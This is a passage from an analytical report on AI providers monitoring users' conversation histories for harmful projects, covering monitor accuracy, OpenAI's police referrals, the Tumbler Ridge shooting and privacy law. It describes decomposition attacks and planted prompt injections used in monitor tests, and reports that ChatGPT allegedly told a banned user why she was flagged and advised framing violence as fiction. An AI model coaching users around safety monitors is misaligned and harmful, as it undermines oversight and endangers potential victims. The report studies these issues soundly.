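Nobody outside the providers knows which row is realistic, and the realistic row surely differs between romance scams and bomb plots. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 10,000 of them belong to harmful projects. The monitor would catch about 9,600 of the harmful conversations and also flag 10 million harmless ones. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times lower than the 10% the benchmark allows.

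A false-positive rate per conversation also does not show how many people are affected. If errors were independent, someone who has 20 innocent conversations a week would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least once at a rate of 10%, and a 26% chance at the grouping monitor's rate of 1.5%. A flag from the grouping monitor means that it refused a request. In practice, errors would probably cluster on certain people, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them would be refused repeatedly.

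Providers have little room to reduce false positives by raising the threshold, because these monitors only give scores from 1 to 10. If 5% of harmless transcripts get the top score, the false-positive rate can't fall below 5% unless the monitor is switched off. When Pramod and colleagues limited the false-positive rate to 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of six combinations of monitor and test. Even with a 10% limit, it had none for four of the nine prompts they borrowed from Chen and colleagues. All four prompts included worked examples, which had helped in the original study.

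The benchmark is also too small to show that any monitor is good enough. Even if a monitor flagged none of the benchmark's 525 harmless transcripts, researchers could be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate was below about 0.6%.

A provider that set its monitor's threshold on its own traffic might get a much lower false-positive rate than in these tests for the same recall, though no published result shows how much lower. The harmless transcripts in the tests are mostly multi-step tasks for an agent, or technical questions close to the dangerous ones. Real traffic also includes everyday requests, such as for a birthday poem, which a monitor should rarely mistake for part of an attack.

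The harmful transcripts are probably less realistic than the harmless ones in the grouping test, many of which are recordings of agents doing real coding tasks. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every decomposition transcript, and the researchers showed it the user's real goal so that it would understand each request. The agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for it. To check whether this made the transcripts easier to detect, the researchers rewrote 50 of them without showing Gemma the goal. The AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. Other clues may remain. For instance, one of the agent's 25 imaginary tools was called "create_virus", and a real product is unlikely to have a tool with that name.

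These figures also come mostly from fixed transcripts, and people who know they are being monitored can change their behavior in ways that make the monitor less effective.

The monitors could still be useful as a first step, because with 96% recall and a 10% false positive rate, a flag raises the odds that a conversation is harmful nearly tenfold.

### What the labels stand for

Revealing intent can mean showing that requests belong to one project, that the project is harmful, or that the person making the requests means to carry it out. The grouping monitor offers the best evidence on whether requests belong together, because it has to find related requests among thousands of unrelated conversations from other accounts. The transcripts that mix in unrelated requests test the same ability within one conversation.

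The buffer experiment is weaker evidence on this point. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues drew each simulated user's history at random, and they don't report requiring a user's harmful requests to come from the same biology question. A monitor could succeed there by noticing that several requests are alarming, without working out how they fit together.

All of the experiments measure whether a monitor can recognize what the researchers define as a harmful project. In the grouping test, these projects were exercises from hacking competitions, which students enter for fun, so a high score means that the monitor can find people doing such exercises in separate pieces. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues set a rule against the exercises so that they could test on realistic hacking tasks, and they state that they are not claiming models should refuse to help with them. In their instructions to the monitor,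 they warn that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

No experiment measures whether a person means to do harm, because the users are simulated and the labels describe only the text. The harmless transcripts in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark are ordinary tasks that an honest user might give an agent, so an AUC of 0.96 shows that a monitor can distinguish a phishing campaign from ordinary office work. It doesn't show that the monitor could distinguish an offender from a novelist, researcher or worried relative asking about the same fraud.

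The test with planted instructions shows how easily a monitor could blame the wrong person. In those transcripts the user is innocent, and someone else has hidden a malicious instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Sometimes the agent obeys it and sometimes it doesn't. The whole-history monitor was barely better than chance at telling these cases apart, with an AUC of 0.52, because the malicious text appears in both. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. A provider can therefore decide when to stop the agent by judging its actions, but would still have to find out who prompted an action before holding it against the account's owner.

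Researchers could come closer to testing intent by adding better harmless cases. They could ask working security testers, crime writers and fraud investigators to use a model for their own projects, and measure how often a monitor confused them with offenders with similar projects. Even then, a monitor that reads only the requests could not distinguish a hired tester from a criminal who sends the same requests in the same order, however much history it keeps.

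## What providers do with a flagged account

When a monitor flags someone, the provider can make the model answer more carefully, close the account or tell the police. If the flag is wrong, a cautious answer does very little harm to an innocent user, but a call to the police could bring armed officers to her door.

OpenAI's procedure is the best documented. Anthropic's threat reports mostly cover hackers, fraudsters and influence operations, and these cases usually end with Anthropic closing the accounts. Microsoft knows its Azure customers' end users only by ID, so it might have little to tell the police about someone planning violence. OpenAI deals with ChatGPT's users directly, so it has a better chance of identifying them.

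### From flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, describes how the company handles suspected violence.

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known ones.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a closer look.
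3. If the offense calls for a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.
4. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

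The deeper investigation resembles the structured professional judgment of threat assessors, except that OpenAI's evidence is mainly the user's own words. Human review adds the most when the monitor was given only a single message, because the rest of the conversation is new evidence and may reveal that the user is writing a play.

OpenAI has treated users who may harm themselves differently from those who threaten others. In September 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that ChatGPT directed these users to crisis hotlines, while human reviewers looked at threats against others. OpenAI may now notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's about signs of acute distress, and in April it was preparing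 to let adults name a trusted contact.

Providers can also take steps between refusing a request and banning an account. In a report covering 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that OpenAI announced further measures in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. These measures could also affect a crime novelist, but a pause is easier to correct than a ban.

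### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a way to carry warnings from one ChatGPT conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from the memory that personalizes its answers. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and hacking.

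Suppose the man who lost his custody case tells ChatGPT that the judge deserves to die. The following week he opens a new chat and asks whether a certain hotel has a side entrance. The question is harmless on its own. If the model had a note about the earlier conversation, it could decline to describe the entrance and try to calm him down.

OpenAI makes the notes only in rare, high-risk situations. It keeps them for a "limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create the notes, how much of the past they should cover, and how long the model should take it into account.

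The company tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvement.

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the improvements are relative, a rise from 10% to 15% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both count as 50%, but the first would still leave most dangerous conversations badly handled. If the notes help, one would expect a larger gain across several conversations than within one, because the model can already read the earlier part of a single conversation. The results for harm to others fit this pattern, but those for self-harm show the opposite.

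OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a note that wrongly records a threat could lead the model to treat the user as suspicious in later chats, without the user knowing why.

In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about most people, but they would never have a note. A harder test would use people whose past conversations often mention violence for innocent reasons, such as crime writers or women describing an abusive husband.

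### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

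Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that some OpenAI safety staff had wanted to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also covers the internal debate.

Van Rootselaar then used another account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

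On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at her former school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

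O'Leary says OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the company had probably begun to reconsider them before the attack. The letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter criteria. Such a review might have brought this account up again.

### Reported contents of the accounts

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Mark Follman, an editor at the magazine Mother Jones. He told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. OpenAI has declined to answer his questions. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources.

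According to Follman, OpenAI banned the original account because Van Rootselaar had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall. When she told ChatGPT about the ban from her new account, it explained what had caused the flag and advised her to present violent material as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests after that, but she got around this by repeating or slightly rewording them. On the day of the attack, she asked what time of the school day shootings take place.

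If this is accurate, ChatGPT helped her avoid the monitor that had caught her. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether its systems ever flagged the new account. Follman says he has asked and received no answer.

### The lawsuits

The family of a critically injured girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March (The Canadian Press, *Family sues OpenAI over mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C*, 2026). In April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On September 2, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco.

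The plaintiffs and OpenAI give different accounts of what happened in June 2025. The table is based on Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, and O'Leary's letter.

| Disputed point | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI maintains |
|---|---|---|
| What the review found | Investigators saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the police | The account did not show credible and imminent planning |
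| Who decided against a referral | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and the investigators do not report to him |
| Why | The company put its public image first | Political and public-relations considerations played no role |

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in the same court on September 21. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants compensation for its recovery costs and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province alleges that the company's leaders did not act on a recommendation to contact the police. Altman has apologized for the failure to alert the police, but Sharma (2026), the province's attorney general, says OpenAI has made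 "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, supports neither side's account of the facts but calls the province's legal theory new and says it faces real obstacles.

### A failure after detection

OpenAI's monitor flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the attack, and human reviewers looked at it. Published accounts describe the content as openly violent, so a filter that read one message at a time might have flagged it too. The case is therefore evidence about how OpenAI handled a correct flag. People often cite it as proof that AI companies should watch conversations more closely, but it doesn't show that a provider could have inferred the plan from harmless-looking requests.

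OpenAI's standard in June 2025 required planning that was both credible and imminent. The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent, and reading the same messages more carefully might not have changed their conclusion. A long gap is not unusual. In the German school attacks discussed earlier, the first leakage or threat came at least 70 days before the attack and sometimes years before. A rule that requires imminence will miss many people who are still months from acting, when there is most time to help them.

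OpenAI had a good reason to stop serving someone who was discussing a massacre, but banning her without taking any further step also left nobody watching her. While the account was open, the company could have watched whether her questions became more specific. After the ban, its monitors could not connect her new account to the old one, so the new account began without a record. Threat assessors would normally keep such a case open and try to manage it.

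It is much harder to say whether OpenAI should have known. The lawsuits concern the attacker's account, but nobody has published how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations, or what became of their owners. If there were 20 such people and one carried out an attack, each had a 5% chance of being the attacker. If there were 20,000, the chance was one in 20,000, and the police would have had to look into all of them to be sure of finding her.

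A referral might also have failed. The police would have had eight months to act and could have compared the conversations with anything else they knew about her, but they might have visited once, found nothing and closed the case.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI has since said that it made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Some 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users over three months.

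*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of arrests or charges, the countries involved, the number of accounts it had reviewed, or the number of referrals in any earlier quarter. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but without data on outcomes nobody can calculate what share of the referrals concerned real plans. The number of referrals could be low because OpenAI refers only the clearest cases, or because its monitors miss most of the others.

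OpenAI's announcement linked to news reports of two cases, one involving cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

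The dates imply that he was in custody by about June 20, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from July to September. It may still be a good example of a referral that protected a child, but an arrest shows only that the police took the information seriously. The lawyer's objection is also reasonable. If ChatGPT had been helping him write a story, its replies might have made that obvious.

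OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. OpenAI now contacts the authorities about violence more often than they ask it for content. In the same six months, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports. These reports are far more numerous partly because US law requires them and partly because a known illegal image is much easier to recognize than an intention.

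OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. OpenAI says the report will include anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not listed the measures it will publish or committed to giving referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful data would be how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police, and what the police found in each case.

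The report should also state how long flags wait for a reviewer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. Delay matters most when an attack is imminent. If Follman is right about the questions Van Rootselaar asked on the day of the attack, a reviewer who read them the next day would have been too late to help the victims.

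### When acting is worth the risk

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between responses. Suppose the provider puts the probability that a flagged user is planning harm at p. Let B be the benefit of acting against a guilty person and C the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which means when

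p > C / (B + C)

At this threshold, the provider acts against B/C innocent people for every guilty one. Someone who thinks stopping one fraud is worth nine mistaken bans should therefore ban accounts with at least a 10% chance of being fraudulent.

The table applies the rule to suspected violence. The numbers are invented, and the unit is the harm done by one needlessly cautious answer.

| Response | C | B | Act when the probability exceeds | Innocent people affected per real case at the threshold |
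|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answer | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Ban | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 19 |
| Police visit | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% | 9 |

A cautious answer has a very low threshold because an innocent user loses so little. This is the best argument for safety summaries, which can do more good than harm even if they are wrong about most of the people they affect. But only about one in 10,000 flags from the hypothetical monitor that screened 900 million users would be right, which is below all three thresholds. After two fully independent reviews, 45% of the remaining flags would be right, which is above all three.

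The ban has a fairly small benefit in the table because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did, or switch to another company's model. If the model is already answering carefully, a ban adds only 901 to the benefit (1,900 − 999) and 99 to the cost (100 − 1), so the threshold for a ban rises from 5% to 9.9%. A provider should compare each response with the next milder one, since doing nothing is rarely the only alternative.

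The threshold for a police visit depends heavily on how often a visit would prevent an attack. The 90,000 in the table could represent a one-in-ten chance that the police stop an attack that does 900,000 units of harm. The threshold falls to about 2% if they would stop half of all attacks and rises to 53% if they would stop one in a hundred. OpenAI's missing outcome data would help narrow this range.

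The harm to an innocent person is uncertain too, because the provider doesn't control what the police or courts do. An officer might have a polite conversation on the doorstep, or a court might keep someone in custody for weeks. Futurism also warns that someone could pose as an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT to get the police to raid that person's home, and that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse.

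A referral does not have to lead to a visit, however. The police can first check whether the person owns a gun or a relative has already complained, and drop the case if they find nothing to support it. These checks reduce the harm from a mistaken referral and add evidence the provider doesn't have, so a provider could reasonably refer people at a lower probability than would justify sending officers. This works only if the police receive few enough referrals to check each one properly.

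Under the rule, imminence is a reason to stop waiting. If an attack may happen tomorrow, the provider has to act on its current estimate of the probability. If the attack is months away, the provider can gather more evidence first, but only if it hasn't closed the account. OpenAI instead treats imminence as a condition for telling the police, so a credible plan for next spring might not qualify. This approach has some merit, because people with distant plans often change their minds and the police may be able to do little in the meantime. But if OpenAI doesn't report such a plan, it should keep the case under review.

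Even a provider that follows the rule may consider only the consequences for itself. Before Tumbler Ridge, a mistaken referral could embarrass OpenAI, while a missed one had rarely harmed it. The company now faces more than thirty lawsuits over a single missed referral, so it has more reason to fear missing one than making one by mistake. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats rather than regulate themselves. A legal duty would take the decision away from people worried about the company's image. It could also push companies to report anything doubtful, as banks do with suspicious payments. Police would then have to pick out someone like Van Rootselaar from thousands of people who had only been angry or writing fiction.

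## What monitoring whole histories costs in privacy

Civil-liberties advocates object to the monitoring itself, even before anyone calls the police, because a company has to store and search every user's conversations to find the few dangerous users.

### The civil-liberties case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, compares a chat log to a handwritten diary. Its examples of what people type include "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". EFF argues that people will be reluctant to ask such questions without privacy. It says the police should need a warrant to read the answers, as they do for letters and emails. It also wants companies to fight bulk orders for user data in court and to warn users before complying with a legal demand, and it wants lawmakers to limit how much data AI companies collect and keep.

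A warrant restrains the police, but it doesn't stop a company from voluntarily sending them a conversation. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, addressed that problem after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He accepts that AI companies need to watch for danger and sometimes act on it, but he objects to forcing them to report more, because a low threshold would expose harmless users to police investigations. Technology companies also handle most people's emails, texts and stored documents, so the same duty would presumably spread to almost everything people write. He would rather make companies publish their criteria and yearly totals.

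Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, worries more about the state reading people's conversations. People use AI to test arguments and explore doubts in private, and he expects them to censor themselves if officials might be reading. He would allow the state access only with a warrant, and only for serious, imminent and credible threats.

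The Walrus' *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (2026) points out that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker well. They had made several mental health calls to her home and had once seized guns from the household, while OpenAI knew only what she had typed. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI could have judged her on its own, but it also strengthens the case for a referral to the police, who had the missing context.

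### What a history adds to a filter

A filter can discard each request after checking it, but a monitor that follows a project for months has to keep the requests or something computed from them. Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that once a conversation is stored, the company may refer it to the police, a government may demand it, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain it, and a hacker may steal it.

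Lawsuits have already exposed conversations on a large scale. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, and within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million. Almost all the conversations belonged to people with no part in the dispute. OpenAI did not collect these chats for monitoring, but a company that kept deleted chats for that purpose would have even more to hand over.

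Individual users' chats have also been used in court. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) reports that the Washington Post found 12 cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. More investigations probably used them, because the police don't have to present everything they obtain. TechSpot describes a case in which a judge let prosecutors use a financial executive's conversations with Claude about possible defenses to fraud charges, because Claude is not a lawyer and the executive's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it.

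A monitor's records could make a user look more suspicious than the full log would. For a crime writer, the buffer that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested might hold thirty questions about poisons and police procedure but none of the chapters she needed the answers for. A thief would learn much less about her from Magnet's list of attack components, but the list wouldn't help a reviewer clear her of suspicion.

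Linking accounts takes away the privacy that some people get from keeping them separate. A woman might use one account for work and another to ask about leaving her husband, and a monitor that groups conversations by meaning could link the two. Such a monitor could also help the police identify people they don't already know about. EFF describes "keyword" warrants, in which the police ask a search company for everyone who typed a certain phrase, and Christakis expects similar warrants for chatbot prompts. A company that had already indexed conversations by meaning could find everyone who had asked roughly the same question, even in different words.

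A model can also use a history to infer things the user never said. It might infer that a man is suicidal or obsessed from a month of chats about a custody hearing, sleepless nights and a judge. OpenAI's safety summaries record some inferences like this, though only in rare, high-risk cases. If the inference is wrong, the man can't easily correct it, because he may not know it exists.

Many users probably don't expect this monitoring. Canadian privacy regulators found that many people would not reasonably have understood that human trainers could review their ChatGPT conversations, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe*. The investigation concerned model training, and OpenAI has agreed to changes that satisfied the federal commissioner, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner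 of Canada regarding a joint investigation*. But users who didn't expect trainers to read their chats presumably didn't expect threat investigators to either.

### Whether people stop asking

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they think somebody may be watching. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic US intelligence agencies could examine.

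*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. After the Snowden leaks in June 2013, views dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the analysis, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Less sensitive articles did not show the same drop. Reading an encyclopedia is legal and nearly always innocent, so most of the people who stopped reading these articles were probably harmless. The size of the effect is less certain, because news also affects how many people read such articles. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, would have raised the earlier figures and made the drop look larger.

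Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* compared Google searches before and after the 2013 Snowden leaks in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people rated as both personally embarrassing and likely to get them into trouble with the government. Some health searches also fell, which suggests that fear of surveillance can spread well beyond the subjects that interest the authorities. This is relevant to chatbots because many people ask them for medical advice.

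Both studies measured the reaction to a worldwide scandal, which attracted much more attention than ordinary monitoring does. Neither followed individual readers, so they can't show who stopped looking or whether anyone was harmed as a result. A chatbot user may also react differently from someone typing a search, because she reveals more about herself but also gets a personal answer she may be unwilling to give up.

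For chatbots, the chilling effect is still mostly a prediction. According to the Walrus article, conversations about difficult emotions will change or stop if users come to believe that anything they type could trigger a police report. Even a small effect could matter. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people. If fear of the police kept one in a hundred of them from saying so, 13,500 people a week would miss whatever help ChatGPT might have offered. OpenAI refers about 15 cases of suspected violence a week. These numbers aren't enough to determine whether the lost help matters more than the referrals, because one referral could save several lives and a hotline number often changes nothing. But an assessment that counted only the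 prevented attacks would leave out a potentially large harm.

### What happened when schools scanned students' accounts

Thousands of American schools do something similar with software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert, which scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported on the results in August 2025.

In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 caused by homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

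If about a third of the alerts were worth attention, that is a far higher share than a monitor looking for rare violence would likely achieve. The main reason is probably that the school was also looking for common problems such as self-harm and bullying. The figure doesn't measure how many students in trouble the software missed.

The most serious case was in Tennessee. Classmates had teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked that they would kill all the Mexicans. The software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

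The software had flagged a sentence worth checking, and an adult who read the rest of the chat could have recognized it as a bad joke. But Tennessee law left little room for that judgment because it requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the message as a teachable moment. Critics of mandatory reporting for AI companies fear the same sequence of events.

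Alerts about self-harm can also lead to involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts led to 72 such hospitalizations over four years. Some may have saved a child's life and others may have been unnecessary, but we can't tell from the count how many of each there were.

Storing the alerts was itself a risk. In an earlier investigation with the Seattle Times, the Associated Press obtained almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that a school district in Vancouver, Washington, had released by accident. In some of them, students wrote about being gay or transgender.

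### Who bears the errors

False alarms affect some innocent people more than others. Crime novelists, security researchers and journalists often have to ask suspicious-looking questions for their work. Journalists may also have sources to protect, and a conversation history that shows a reporter wasn't planning a crime could also identify the person who told her about it.

*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who thinks that only behavior across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. This puts users' privacy in conflict with their protection from false suspicion. Six months of drafts would be excellent evidence that a user is a novelist, but only if the company has kept them.

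Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University whom Kitson also quotes, warns that monitoring tools may flag members of minority groups more often because the tools' training data is biased. A monitor that counts many indicators would magnify such a bias, as in Pollanen's example of the two neighborhoods.

Unlike novelists, people in distress may mean what they say when they say it. In April 2026 an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. According to Particle News, the FBI had alerted the French authorities. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and went from custody to involuntary hospital treatment. The criminal case was a false alarm, and arrest by armed police is a frightening way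 to begin treatment, but the alert may have been right as a way of finding someone who needed care.

Claude users face similar risks. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who was charged with a second-degree felony after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to the arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, which prompted a human review. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) says that Anthropic has not confirmed the case and that the woman used Claude like a diary. If she did, the sheriff's office might never have learned of the alleged threats had the company not reported them.

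### The law in Europe, Canada and the United States

EU data protection law lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep it only as long as those purposes require. It gives extra protection to notes about someone's mental health. It also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects, so a company that let software ban people without human review could violate it. The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A monitor that flags specific conduct therefore seems easier to defend than one that rates how dangerous a person is.

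The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must promptly tell the person concerned in writing. Another provision lets it report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative. Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they make (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). If a user expressed an intention to cause serious harm, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis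 service with human staff. The bill would not require companies to report users, but a review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. The bill is still before Parliament, and Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, describes testifying at a committee hearing in December.

Critics doubt that reporting would stay voluntary in practice. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that vague duties and heavy penalties will push companies to send doubtful cases to the police. It adds that nobody can find every prohibited conversation without examining a vast number of lawful ones. But a compulsory rule might change little for companies that already refer people. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor quoted by the Lethbridge Herald (2026), expected that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the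 policy OpenAI already had.

A second Canadian bill, C-22, would let police seek a court's authority to request subscriber information from foreign companies such as OpenAI, according to Global News, but would not require AI companies to report anyone. Hannaford objects that the bill lowers the standard for getting such information from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "reasonable grounds to suspect". A Senate committee amended the bill in November, as MobileSyrup's *Senate committee makes amendments to lawful access bill* (2026) reports.

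In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications providers from giving the government the contents of users' messages. One exception applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the wider law containing this act covers chatbots, because courts have long treated what people type into websites as electronic communications. If so, the emergency exception would cover reporting an attack planned for tomorrow much more easily than one planned for next spring. OpenAI's decision to rely less on signs of imminence could therefore bring some referrals close to the exception's limit, although the company might argue that users consented by accepting its terms.

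The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, restricts the government, not private companies. If a company's reviewer reads a conversation for the company's own reasons, the police can usually read the same conversation without a warrant, but they need one to search further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator had needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Under that approach, police may need a warrant to read a conversation that a company refers to them without human review, though other appeals courts have disagreed with *Wilson*.

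A private search can become a government search if the government requires it or is closely enough involved. If the government forced AI companies to scan all conversations for threats, courts might treat the scans as warrantless searches and exclude the evidence. US law on child exploitation avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

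### What the safeguards give up

Providers can limit the intrusion in several ways, and most of them cost some detection.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What detection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old conversations, from lawsuits, thieves and police demands | Slow projects, and connections to earlier accounts |
| Searching a history only after a complaint or open threat | The pasts of most users | Projects in which every request looks harmless |
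| Aggregate analysis | The identities of individual users | People acting alone |
| Chats the provider can't read | Conversations, from nearly everyone except the user | Human review, referral and links between accounts |
| Appeals | People whom the provider has wrongly banned | Little, though explanations may teach offenders what to avoid |
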